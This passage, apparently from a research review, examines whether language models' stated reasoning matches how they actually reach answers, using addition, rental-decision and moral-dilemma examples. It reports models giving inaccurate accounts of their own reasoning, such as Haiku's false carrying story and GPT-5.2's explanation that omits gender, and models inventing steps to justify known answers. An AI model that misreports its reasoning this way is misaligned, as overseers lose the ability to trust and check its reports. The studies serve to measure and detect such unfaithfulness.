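The paper gives two possible explanations. The models may have written ratings that suited the description while nothing relevant changed inside them. Or the description may have changed their internal state, which they then reported accurately, as a patient may honestly report less pain after taking a placebo. The experiment can't distinguish between these.

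Ratings of strain differ from reports of steps, so the result doesn't show that a stated procedure would change in the same way. But the method would work for stated procedures, and the placebo explanation would be less of a problem. The letting agent could show the model its earlier decision and ask in one conversation, "What rule did you use?" and in another, "What rule did you use? Most agents look at job history." The model made the decision before either question, so the wording can't have changed how it did so. If the model gives a different rule in answer to the second question, at least one report is false or incomplete.

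The agent would need to ask each question several times, because the rule might change between runs even when the question's wording stays the same. It would also need to compare the rules by running them on a set of applicants, because rules that are worded differently can give the same results. For example, "income at least three times the rent" and "rent at most a third of income" give the same verdict on every applicant.

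### Repeatable reports can be false

A batch-invariant server can make a model state the same rule 1,000 times out of 1,000. If the model made the rule up to suit its answer, it will make up the same rule every time. Agreement between the reports adds no evidence that the model followed the rule, because they all come from the same calculation.

A model can also describe its procedure accurately when its verdicts vary from one run to the next. For example, it might correctly report that it always approves applicants who earn more than four times the rent, always refuses those who earn less than twice the rent, and may approve or refuse anyone in between. An experimenter could test this description by checking whether the verdicts vary in the middle band and nowhere else.

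Determinism makes the experiment cleaner. If the server always returns the same output for the same prompt, any change in the answer must come from a change in the prompt. The experimenter still has to work out whether the applicant's details or the wording caused the new answer.

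## Can the stated steps give the right answers and still be a false account?

A model can report a procedure that it never used but that gives the same answers as its own calculation on every input. Addition is the best-documented case, because researchers have both a model's account of how it added two numbers and evidence of how it calculated the sum internally.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

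Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

Lindsey and colleagues found two calculations running in parallel inside the network. One estimated the rough size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results. This amounts to choosing the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, though the researchers don't write the step as arithmetic. That number is 95, which is 3 away, while 85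 is 7 away.

Different numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so this method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If Haiku's estimates are always that good, its own method and the carrying method agree on every addition. An experimenter could tell Haiku to add all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 by carrying, then compare the results with its direct answers. If Haiku carried correctly, all the answers would match, and the test would appear to confirm a false report.

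Haiku's report was partly accurate. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no sign that it carried the 1 or added the tens digits separately. They think the mismatch comes from training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through automatic adjustments to the network, which can produce a method that nobody wrote down.

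### How researchers get evidence from inside a model

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model that approximates Haiku using 30 million "features". Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, they traced how features strengthened or weakened one another between the question and the answer. They plotted an addition feature's activity over all 10,000 sums to work out what it did.

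A trace of this kind describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the features' activity in Haiku itself. In one test, Haiku had to predict the publication year in a reference to a journal article. The volume number was 36 and the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. This is good evidence that the feature helps to set the last digit, because changing a feature that Haiku didn't use would not have had this effect.

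The result makes it likely that Haiku's account of carrying was false, but doesn't prove it. The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples are the successes. Even in those, the traces capture a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model leaves a remainder that nobody can interpret, and it doesn't explain attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. Haiku could therefore have a carrying mechanism that the trace missed. The comparison with Haiku's account also rests on a single sum.

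### Other accounts of how models add

Three 2025 studies of addition in open-weight models reached different conclusions. None compared a model's workings with its own account of them, but the studies show what a true account might have to include.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models add by turning dials. On a dial with ten positions, starting at 6 and moving on 9 places leads to 5, the last digit of the sum. On a dial with 100 positions, starting at 36 and moving on 59 places leads to 95. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number a by its size and by its position on dials with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 places. The position on each dial is the pair

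cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

These pairs and the size together form a shape the researchers call a generalized helix. To check that GPT-J uses it, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with a helix built for the right one. The score of the right answer rose by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's real internal state for the right number. But they couldn't isolate the calculation that turns the dials for two numbers into the dials for their sum. They also warn that this method may be one of several a model uses together.

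Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that models work out each digit separately. In Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, they looked for groups of neurons that respond to the hundreds, the tens or the units, then copied one group's activity from one problem into another. In their example, the model should answer 578 to 347 + 231, but it answers 573 when the units group's activity is copied from 261 + 512 = 773. In Llama 3 8B, swaps like this changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for Llama 3 70B were lower, between 15% and 33.5%.

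These experiments mostly avoided carries. When the researchers copied in units that should have produced a carry, Llama 3 8B mostly shifted towards answers with the new last digit but an unchanged tens digit. They infer that another part of the network probably handles carrying.

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) describes addition in Llama 3 8B Instruct as a sequence of stages, with similar results for Mistral 7B. The evidence comes from probes, small classifiers used to read information from the model's internal state at each layer. In Llama, the probes could read the carries and the sum almost perfectly by layer 19 of 32, but they couldn't reliably read the individual digits of the sum until about layer 28.

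This order seems to contradict Baeumel and colleagues, who found the digit groups operating in layers 15 to 24 of a closely related model. But Yan's probes for the sum only had to tell apart ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, so a probe could have scored perfectly by reading only the last digit. The digit probes were also trained on fewer problems (1,000 instead of 4,000). The apparent order may therefore come from the design of the probes. Yan also acknowledges that a probe can find information that the model never uses.

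The accounts of Haiku and Llama 3 both include a separate path for the last digit, but Haiku seems to estimate the rest of the number, while Llama 3 works out the other digits exactly. The accounts could both be true, since the models are different. The dials are harder to reconcile with the digit groups, because Kantamneni and Tegmark studied Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B. The dial with 100 positions represents the last two digits together, while the digit groups treat them separately. The units group might take its input from the dial with ten positions, in which case the two studies would be describing different stages of one process, but neither study tests this.

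The explanation "I carried the 1" might therefore be more accurate for Llama 3 8B than for Haiku. None of these studies covers a current frontier model, which may add in some other way.

### Why outputs can't single out one procedure

Any set of answers could come from more than one procedure. A model could add numbers below 100 by carrying, by estimating and fixing the last digit, or by memorising all 10,000 sums. If it made no mistakes, its answers would be the same in each case. Three-digit sums would expose a model that had memorised only the smaller ones, but not a model that had memorised the three-digit sums too.

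Wrong answers reveal more about a model's method than right ones do. Suppose a weaker model says that it adds by carrying, but its wrong answers are always off by exactly ten. It might carry but sometimes forget the carried 1. Or it might round both numbers to the nearest ten, add them, and give the number closest to that total that has the right last digit (the lower one if two are equally close). Two of the following sums are discriminating inputs.

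| Sum | Correct answer | Carrying, with any carry forgotten | Rounding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 + 52 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| 28 + 49 | 77 | 67 | 77 |
| 34 + 54 | 88 | 88 | 78 |

In the last row, the rounding method adds 30 and 50 to get 80, and the nearest number to 80 that ends in 8 is 78. If the model keeps answering 78, a forgotten carry can't be the reason, because 4 + 4 produces no carry. The rounding method explains the mistake and predicts which other sums the model will get wrong.

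But another procedure would give the same answers. The model might add column by column, as it says, but take its carries from a memorised table with one entry for each pair of last digits. Suppose a quarter of the entries are wrong. If the carry for 4 and 4 is −1, then 34 + 54 comes out as 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 tens and 8 ones, or 78. The rounding method's mistakes depend only on the two last digits, so some table reproduces all of them. A model using that table would never round or estimate anything, but it would give the same answer to every sum as a model that did.

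The rounding method is simpler because it replaces 100 table entries with one short rule. That is a reasonable ground for preferring it, but trained networks don't always use the simplest method. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku relies on a memorised table to add single digits.

Internal evidence can distinguish between procedures that produce the same outputs. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) states the general principle that different causal structures can produce the same observations but respond differently to an intervention. If the weaker model uses the rounding method, raising its internal estimate for 34 + 54 from 80 to 90 would change its answer from 78 to 88. A model that uses the faulty carry table has no such estimate to change.

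### What tests on outputs measure

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency, because they never compare the explanation with the process inside the model. A model might produce its answers and its explanations through separate mechanisms, and the two could still be consistent. Haiku's account of carrying would pass a re-execution test in this way.

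They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests gave different results. This fits their argument, since tests that all measured faithfulness well should mostly agree. They also expected this because each test sets up a different situation.

They summarize self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Passing a re-execution test is also not sufficient, but it isn't necessary either, because execution errors and random variation can make an accurate report fail.

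Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which looks at how the model uses its input. It builds on SHAP, which estimates how much each token of the input contributes to the output. If φ_j is the contribution of token j, its share is

r_j = φ_j / Σ_i |φ_i|

CC-SHAP calculates these shares once for the answer and once for the explanation, then measures how closely they match. The CC-SHAP paper calls this a small step towards measuring faithfulness and doesn't claim that the method fully measures it. CC-SHAP probably wouldn't have caught Haiku's false report, because the numbers 36 and 59 matter most to both the answer and the explanation.

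Other researchers have responded by examining the model's internal workings. NeuroFaith, a 2025 framework, identifies the main concepts in an explanation and tests whether they influence the model's prediction inside the network. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) looks for features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons in writing. Switching off these shared features had a similarly large effect in both cases, and the features active only during written reasoning added no further effect.

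Tests like these can expose an explanation that cites something the model ignored, but they are less suited to detecting a false account of the steps. The last digits 6 and 9 matter both in the method Haiku reported and in the one it seems to have used, so the false report could pass a test that only checked whether those digits mattered. To catch it, a researcher would also have to check the carried 1.

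### When the model writes its steps first

Haiku explained its answer after giving it, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. When a model writes its steps first, it can use them to reach the answer. But checking the arithmetic doesn't show that it used them, because the steps and the sum can both be correct even if the model didn't rely on the steps.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, tested this at Brown University with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. For 111 + 435, the written steps are 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers prepared 256 such chains in a fixed format based on the model's own writing, changed a number in each, such as the second 511 to 611, and looked at what the model wrote next. If the model relied on the changed number, it should write 641, whereas 541 must have come from somewhere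 else.

Across five kinds of step, the model followed the changed number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when a step only required copying the finished sum, the model copied the changed sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that, at least half the time, the model's answer was already fixed independently of the written steps.

Their further experiments make that conclusion doubtful. The number 511 appears twice in the chain, first as a result and then as the start of the next addition. When the researchers changed only the second copy, the model followed it 21.1% of the time, but when they changed both, it followed them every time. The sum also appears twice at the end of the chain, and the model ignored a change to the last copy alone but followed a change to both 99.2% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B therefore seems to use its written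 steps when they are consistent and to rely on other information when they conflict.

Kang and colleagues found more direct evidence that the change itself alters how the model works. They recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, while it worked through 20 other sums with no errors. They then forced the model to use these patterns on the chains with a changed second 511. The model followed the changed number 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1%. With patterns from chains that also contained a changed number, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so forcing a pattern on the model doesn't explain the rise. When no number has been changed, the model probably relies on this step much more than the first experiment suggested.

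The effect was weaker at most of the other steps, and forcing normal attention patterns at the step that copies the finished sum made the model less likely to follow the change. The researchers think this step draws on several sources of the original answer, so disturbing the network leaves some of them intact.

The researchers also let the model continue writing after they changed a step. In 60 continuations that they labelled by hand, the model openly corrected the error 73.3% of the time and carried it through to a wrong answer 3.3% of the time. In the rest, it reached the right answer without first noting the error, sometimes by inventing a step. For example, after the researchers changed 100 to 500 in a chain for 252 + 175, the model continued with 252 + 500 − 325, which gives the correct 427. Subtracting 325 makes sense only if the model already had the answer or had worked out how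 far off the altered step was. The 60 continuations came from only five sums, but when a language model labelled all 3,072 continuations, the same four kinds of response appeared, and open correction was again the most common.

The step with 325 would pass a re-execution test because its arithmetic is right. But the step is a justification made up to reach a known result, even though the model wrote it before its final answer. This may be more likely with three-digit addition, which the model may be able to do without written steps. Kang and colleagues expect models to depend more on their written steps in harder problems, but suspect that some made-up justification will remain.

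These results also make it harder to sort steps into real and fake ones. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a step "true thinking" if the model follows it to produce its answer and "decorative" if it has little causal effect. The researchers measure this effect by making small random changes to the numbers in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. By that kind of measure, the number 511 in Kang and colleagues' chains would look mostly decorative if they changed one copy of it, but entirely real if they changed both.

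## Does it matter who or what carries out the stated steps?

A letting agent who wants to apply the model's stated rule to new applicants can give it to the same model, another model, a colleague or a computer program. The choice can change the result because each deals differently with what the rule leaves out.

Suppose the model reports the rule "income at least three times the rent" and has been counting income before tax. An applicant earns 3,000 before tax and 2,500 after it, and the flat costs 900. Three times 900 is 2,700, so she passes only if income is counted before tax. When the same model executes the rule, it will probably count income before tax again. The answers will then match, and nobody will notice that the rule is missing a detail. Another model might count income after tax and refuse her. That disagreement would expose the missing detail, though at first it would look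 as if the first model had misreported its rule.

A program can't run the rule until someone decides which figure to use, so the programmer has to add something that isn't in the report. The programmer may also leave out an instruction such as being "a little more lenient with long-standing tenants", because there is no obvious way to code it. But a program carries out the steps without slips, which is why it outperformed GPT-4 at applying GPT-4's own rules in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. To see how much the translation into code matters, the agent can have two people write the program independently and look at the applicants for whom the programs give different results.

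Another model may also be bad at continuing reasoning that it didn't write. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), Gemma-3-1B took over maths solutions after Llama-3.1-70B had written the first quarter, and accuracy was 36%, compared with a baseline of 61%. *Reasoning Relay* suggests that each model family has its own reasoning patterns. But the Gemma model is about 70 times smaller than the Llama, so it may just be worse at maths.

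### Hiding the problem from the executor

An executor that can see the original problem may ignore the steps and solve the problem itself. Yang's TRUE method prevents this by showing the executor, GPT-4o-mini, only the steps. Yang calls these steps an executable specification and counts them as trustworthy if the executor reaches the correct answer.

On four further benchmarks, the executor recovered the correct answer for about 95% of the competition maths and code problems that GPT-4o-mini had solved, 86% of the exam questions and 68% of the puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

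The puzzle figure was 96% with ordinary step-by-step prompting but 46% when the model had to write a plan before solving the problem. The original answers were about equally accurate with both prompts. Yang treats the failures as a sign of less faithful reasoning, but the plans may just have left out details that the model filled in as it worked.

The steps for the maths problems contained much of the solution. GPT-4o-mini solved 74% of the competition problems by itself, but reached the right answer on 98% when it executed steps written by the stronger Qwen3.5-35B. The problems were hidden from it while it executed the steps, so it can't have solved them independently. Hiding the problem works less well for factual questions, because a step such as "identify the largest planet" reveals the question, and a language model can answer it from memory. TRUE's tools for arithmetic and fixed rules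 are meant to stop the model from relying on its memory, but Yang acknowledges that the method is only as reliable as the model interpreting the steps.

TRUE scores the executed answer against the correct one, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 would pass. Checking whether the executor reproduces the original model's mistakes would test the account better. On the code problems, with ordinary step-by-step prompting, the original and executed answers were both wrong 52% of the time, but Yang's measures count all these cases as failures, whether or not the two answers matched.

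### What another model does with borrowed reasoning

*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model succeeds with another model's reasoning when it can also see the problem. The researchers gave weaker models the reasoning of stronger ones, a tenth at a time. After each tenth, the weaker model either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning. With the complete reasoning, the weaker models came within a point of the stronger ones' accuracy on competition maths and multiple-choice exam questions, and within four points on logic puzzles.

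On the maths problems, models that had to answer immediately mostly copied the answer from the borrowed text. In 94.5% of cases, they first got the answer right only after the text had stated it. When models could continue reasoning, 88% of first successes came before the answer appeared in the text. These models solved only 16% to 46% of the problems by themselves, so the unfinished reasoning probably helped them.

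On the exam questions, by contrast, 64% of first successes came before the text stated the answer when models had to answer immediately, and some models did much better than others before they had seen any reasoning. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this to what the models already knew. On the logic puzzles, which have answers with many parts, the text had revealed 83% of the parts on average by the time a model first answered correctly.

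A second model given the stated steps can reach the right answer by copying it from the text, following the steps, or relying on its own knowledge. Removing the answer from the text rules out only copying.

### When several models agree

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) removed explicit answers from reasoning before passing it between five models. On questions that required calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes, agreement among the models rose from a baseline of 25% to 66% when they shared the same reasoning. On tasks that required working out an instruction from examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

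The models also agreed on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the clinical questions right without any reasoning, but 24% with reasoning borrowed from a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. The borrowed reasoning must have influenced its answers, because its score wouldn't have dropped if it had relied only on its own knowledge.

Agreement of this kind shows that the text leads different readers to the same answer, but not that the model that wrote the text got its answer that way. Any competent model that followed Haiku's account of carrying would get 95 for 36 + 59. For this reason, Pal and colleagues distinguish what they measure from faithfulness. They also warn that models may share a bias. If five models learned from similar text that "income" means income before tax, they would fill the gap in the letting agent's rule the same way, and using five executors would be little better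 than using one.

Agreement can also increase without the reasoning improving. After one small model was trained further, agreement among the five models that used its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

There is little evidence about people carrying out the stated steps. Pal and colleagues asked 15 researchers in computing and healthcare to rate how clear the models' reasoning was on the clinical questions, and the reasoning that produced more agreement among models tended to get better ratings. But the participants didn't use the steps to calculate anything, partly because many lacked the medical expertise.

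### Training a model to write steps that others can follow

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) used agreement between models as a training reward. In their method, REMUL, a "speaker" model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and give each part to three "listener" models, which also see the question and continue to their own answers. The speaker earns one point, up to a total of nine, each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The researchers call this soft execution because a model continues the reasoning instead of a program running it.

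The researchers trained two speaker models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on 1,250 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. They then tested both models on logic grid puzzles, murder mysteries, formal logic questions and a harder version of BIG-Bench Hard. For one measure of faithfulness, they added a hint to a question, such as "I think the answer is Option A". If the model changed its answer, they checked whether its explanation mentioned the hint.

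Rewarding agreement alone made Qwen3-14B mention the hint 4.1 percentage points more often, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy and made the model mention hints less often. Combining the two rewards lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by an average of about 1.5 points and its rate of mentioning hints by 2.2 points, compared with before training.

The rewards probably conflict because clear reasoning towards a wrong answer can earn all nine points for agreement, while a correct answer that no listener reaches earns none of them. The weighting may also have contributed, since a correct answer was worth only three points in the researchers' formula. A different balance might have worked better.

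REMUL avoids the conflict by training for the two goals separately. It first rewards agreement, then trains the model on correct final answers without directly training the reasoning text. After this training, both speaker models mentioned hints 2.5 points more often, and accuracy rose by 1.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 1.5 for Phi-4. Qwen3-14B's answers also became slightly more sensitive to mistakes inserted into its reasoning. The gains are small, but they suggest that writing for other readers can make a model's reasoning a little more faithful.

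In an additional experiment, Sivakumaran and colleagues replaced the three different listeners with three copies of the speaker. On the logic grids, the improvement in mentioning hints shrank from 2.8 points to 0.7, while accuracy hardly changed. This fits the worry that a model can follow its own incomplete steps because it makes the same unstated assumptions it made when writing them.

Because the listeners can see the question, they may agree with the speaker without using its reasoning. The reward doesn't adjust for the answers they would have given without it. A speaker could also earn reward by stating its answer early, but the results don't suggest that this was the main effect. After training, Qwen3-14B generally needed slightly more of its reasoning before it could answer correctly.

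### Three controls

An experimenter can check whether an executor uses the steps by running it with no steps, with steps written by another model, and with the stated steps after one deliberate change. Suppose the executor, on its own judgement, would approve an applicant who earns 3,000 before tax, would pay 900 in rent and has had her job for six months.

| What the executor gets with the application | Verdict if it follows the steps | Verdict if it ignores them |
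|---|---|---|
| Stated steps: approve if income before tax is at least three times the rent | Approve | Approve |
| No steps | No steps to follow | Approve |
| Another model's steps: approve if she has had her job for at least a year | Refuse | Approve |
| Stated steps with one change: four times the rent instead of three | Refuse | Approve |

The executor would have approved this applicant without the stated steps, so its approval with them is uninformative by itself. If it still approves her when the rule is changed to the four-times rule, which requires an income of 3,600, it isn't following the steps. Its earlier agreement with the original model then can't count as evidence for that model's report. The test works only with applicants who would get different decisions under the original and changed rules.

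The other two controls also provide baselines across many applicants. Suppose the executor matches the original model's direct answers on 80 of 100 applicants when given no steps, 88 when given the stated steps, and 87 when given steps that another model wrote after reading the same past decisions. The stated steps then help, but barely more than the other model's steps.

Passing all these checks shows only that the executor follows instructions, which it would do even if the report were false.

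### How often do models ignore a changed step?

For *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning and had the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, and the model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%. On a scale from 0 (the answer never changes) to 1, the effect of such mistakes ranged from 0.07 for easy science questions to 0.52 for algebra problems.

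That test counted any change of answer, but a mistake can disrupt a model even if the model doesn't follow it. In newer experiments, researchers often predict what the new answer should be. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed calculation turns the intermediate steps into the answer. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking rubric items true or false and adding up their points. When the researchers flip an item, only one new grade is correct.

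The 12 models often gave answers that matched their own steps but didn't change those answers after the steps were edited. The most extreme case was Qwen3-235B, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off, on a task that required tracing a short program line by line. Its answer matched its own trace 74% of the time but an edited trace only 17% of the time. Somov and colleagues think capable models ignored the trace and worked out the answer from the program, which they could still see.

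Telling the models to prioritize the edited steps didn't reliably help. With the strongest wording, Qwen3-8B was consistent both before and after the edit in 63% of chemistry cases, up from 52%, but on a fact-checking task the figure fell from 31% to 21%. Having the model pass the steps to a program that calculated the answer worked much better, and in most cases cut the loss of consistency after an edit to less than three percentage points. Somov and colleagues infer that many of the original failures came from difficulty with the calculation. But the program also prevented the model from substituting its own answer, so the improvement doesn't show which problem was more common.

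Models seem more likely to follow a changed step when they find the task hard. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B and let the model continue from there. It followed the change to a wrong answer in 4% of cases on grade-school maths, 22% on exam questions and 41% on BIG-Bench Hard. Its original accuracy on these was 87%, 75% and 58%. The type of change doesn't explain the trend, because changes to numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic problems. The 41% is uncertain because human reviewers disagreed with many of the labels in one group of BIG-Bench Hard cases.

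Choosing a model to carry out the steps is awkward because a strong model may solve the problem without them, while a weak one may make mistakes in following them. The ideal executor can do each step but can't solve the problem without being told how. Even a strong model can be put in that position by hiding the problem from it.

The kind of change made to the steps matters too. A strong model will probably correct "three times 900 is 3,100" because the mistake is obvious. Changing "three times the rent" to "four times the rent" is a better test because both rules are reasonable. Deleting a step is a weaker test than changing it, because the remaining steps may contain the same information. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing any single step changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answers to 486 medical questions less than 2% of the time. That could mean the model didn't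 need its written reasoning, or that it could easily fill a one-step gap.

Models can follow changed steps closely in other settings. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B chains of facts about invented words, which it couldn't know from training. When they edited one step in its reasoning, the model gave exactly the predicted new answer 88% of the time. When they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal representation of that step, it did so 77% of the time. They conclude that editing text overstates how much a model relies on its steps. But replacing the representation of the original fact in the prompt changed the answer only 83% of the time, so part of the gap may come from the limits of the internal method. Editing the text is the more direct test of an executor, because its job is to follow the steps as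 written.

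## Do a model's explanations help predict its answers to altered questions?

Researchers can also test an explanation without having anyone carry out its steps. They show it to an observer, either a person or another model, who uses it to predict how the original model will answer an altered version of the question. They then ask the original model the altered question in a fresh conversation. They don't tell it to follow the steps it described, so the observer is predicting a direct answer.

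For example, a colleague of the letting agent who reads the model's three-times rule will expect the model to refuse an applicant who earns 2,900 a month when the rent is 1,000. If the model approves her anyway, the explanation has misled the colleague.

An observer who predicts a model's answers by applying its stated rule to the letter is re-executing that rule from outside the model. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes scoring explanations by how well an observer can predict from them, gives the example of a model that explains, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". A short program could apply this rule to predict which prompts the model would refuse. But an observer can also predict from explanations that aren't executable procedures. For example, "Her income comfortably covers the rent" suggests that a pay rise wouldn't change the verdict.

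Observers can also use whatever else they know, so they may predict an answer correctly without any help from the explanation. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how they account for this.

### Eagles and penguins

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test for explanations written in ordinary language. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions.

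GPT-4 made a mistake of this kind. It said a BLT would be hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't often eat pork. But when the researchers asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it said no.

Chen and colleagues scored explanations with two measures, both of which use only altered questions whose answers follow from the explanation and common knowledge. For example, the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use them, so the question of whether pigs can use chopsticks would count. The same question would not count if the explanation were "omnivores can eat meat."

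precision = share of these questions on which the observer's prediction matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

The explanation "All birds can fly" has high generality because it implies answers about penguins, ostriches and sparrows. An explanation about eagles' wings would imply fewer answers, and they would be more alike.

Language models wrote ten altered questions for each explanation, and paid workers made the predictions. The original questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, and was similar whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not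 improve precision.

An observer might have come close to 80% precision without using the explanations. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly, so if the altered questions were about as hard, an observer who knew the correct answers and always predicted them would have been right about 76% of the time.

In one check, the researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and made it explain the wrong answer instead. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, although the observers knew as much as before, which shows that they weren't ignoring the explanations. The check doesn't show how well the observers would have done with no explanation.

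### Predictions with and without the explanation

Later studies measure the explanation's effect directly by having the observer predict twice. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The observer first predicts the model's answer to the altered question after seeing that question, the original question and the model's answer to the original. The observer then predicts again after also seeing the explanation, so any consistent improvement should come from the explanation.

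*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies this design to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its questions come from seven datasets. Six are tables on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who leave their jobs, incomes and bank marketing. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The researchers turned each row of a table into a short description, and the model answered yes or no and explained its answer.

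For the six tables, each altered question was another real row that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. For the dilemmas, each altered question changed how many characters of each kind were at risk. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions from each dataset, or 7,000 in all. Five models acted as observers.

Adding ten points to an accuracy of 85% is harder than adding ten to 60%, so the researchers divide the improvement by the most that was possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG. If A₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it, then

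NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 70.37% to 81.19%. That is 10.82 points out of a possible 29.63, which gives an NSG of 36.5%, the highest of the 18 models. Qwen 3 0.6B had the lowest NSG, 11.0%, with accuracy rising from 65.73% to 69.51%, or 3.78 points out of a possible 34.27. An NSG of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative NSG means they made predictions less accurate.

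The baseline keeps some false reports from getting credit. An observer who can add could predict Claude 3.5 Haiku's sums without reading its false account of carrying the 1, so the account would not improve the observer's accuracy.

Even with explanations, the observers mispredicted Gemma 3 4B's answers almost one time in five. Some errors are unavoidable because a model's answers vary randomly between runs, and the researchers estimated how many by running two models repeatedly. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual NSG was about 35% for both, so random variation explains less than half of the gap between 35% and 100%.

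The results also varied between datasets. Averaged over all the models, NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, which means the observers predicted its choices better without reading its explanations.

### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. In an online summary of the results, they use the stronger term "egregious unfaithfulness". Among the models for which the paper lists a rate, the rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B.

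In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. The explanation didn't mention gender, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

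Some cases that meet the definition are less clear than this one. The definition requires the observers to be wrong when they see the explanation, even if they would also have been wrong without it. Some would have been, perhaps because the altered case was a close call or the model's answer to it was a fluke. The figures of roughly 5% to 15% are therefore an upper limit on how often an explanation caused all five observers to go wrong.

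The other datasets don't support the idea that models mainly hide their use of sensitive characteristics, though the GPT-5.2 example might suggest it. In the income data, changing a person's race, sex or age didn't make a highly misleading explanation more likely. In the breast cancer data, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made such an explanation 1.83 times as likely. The researchers think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter to the task.

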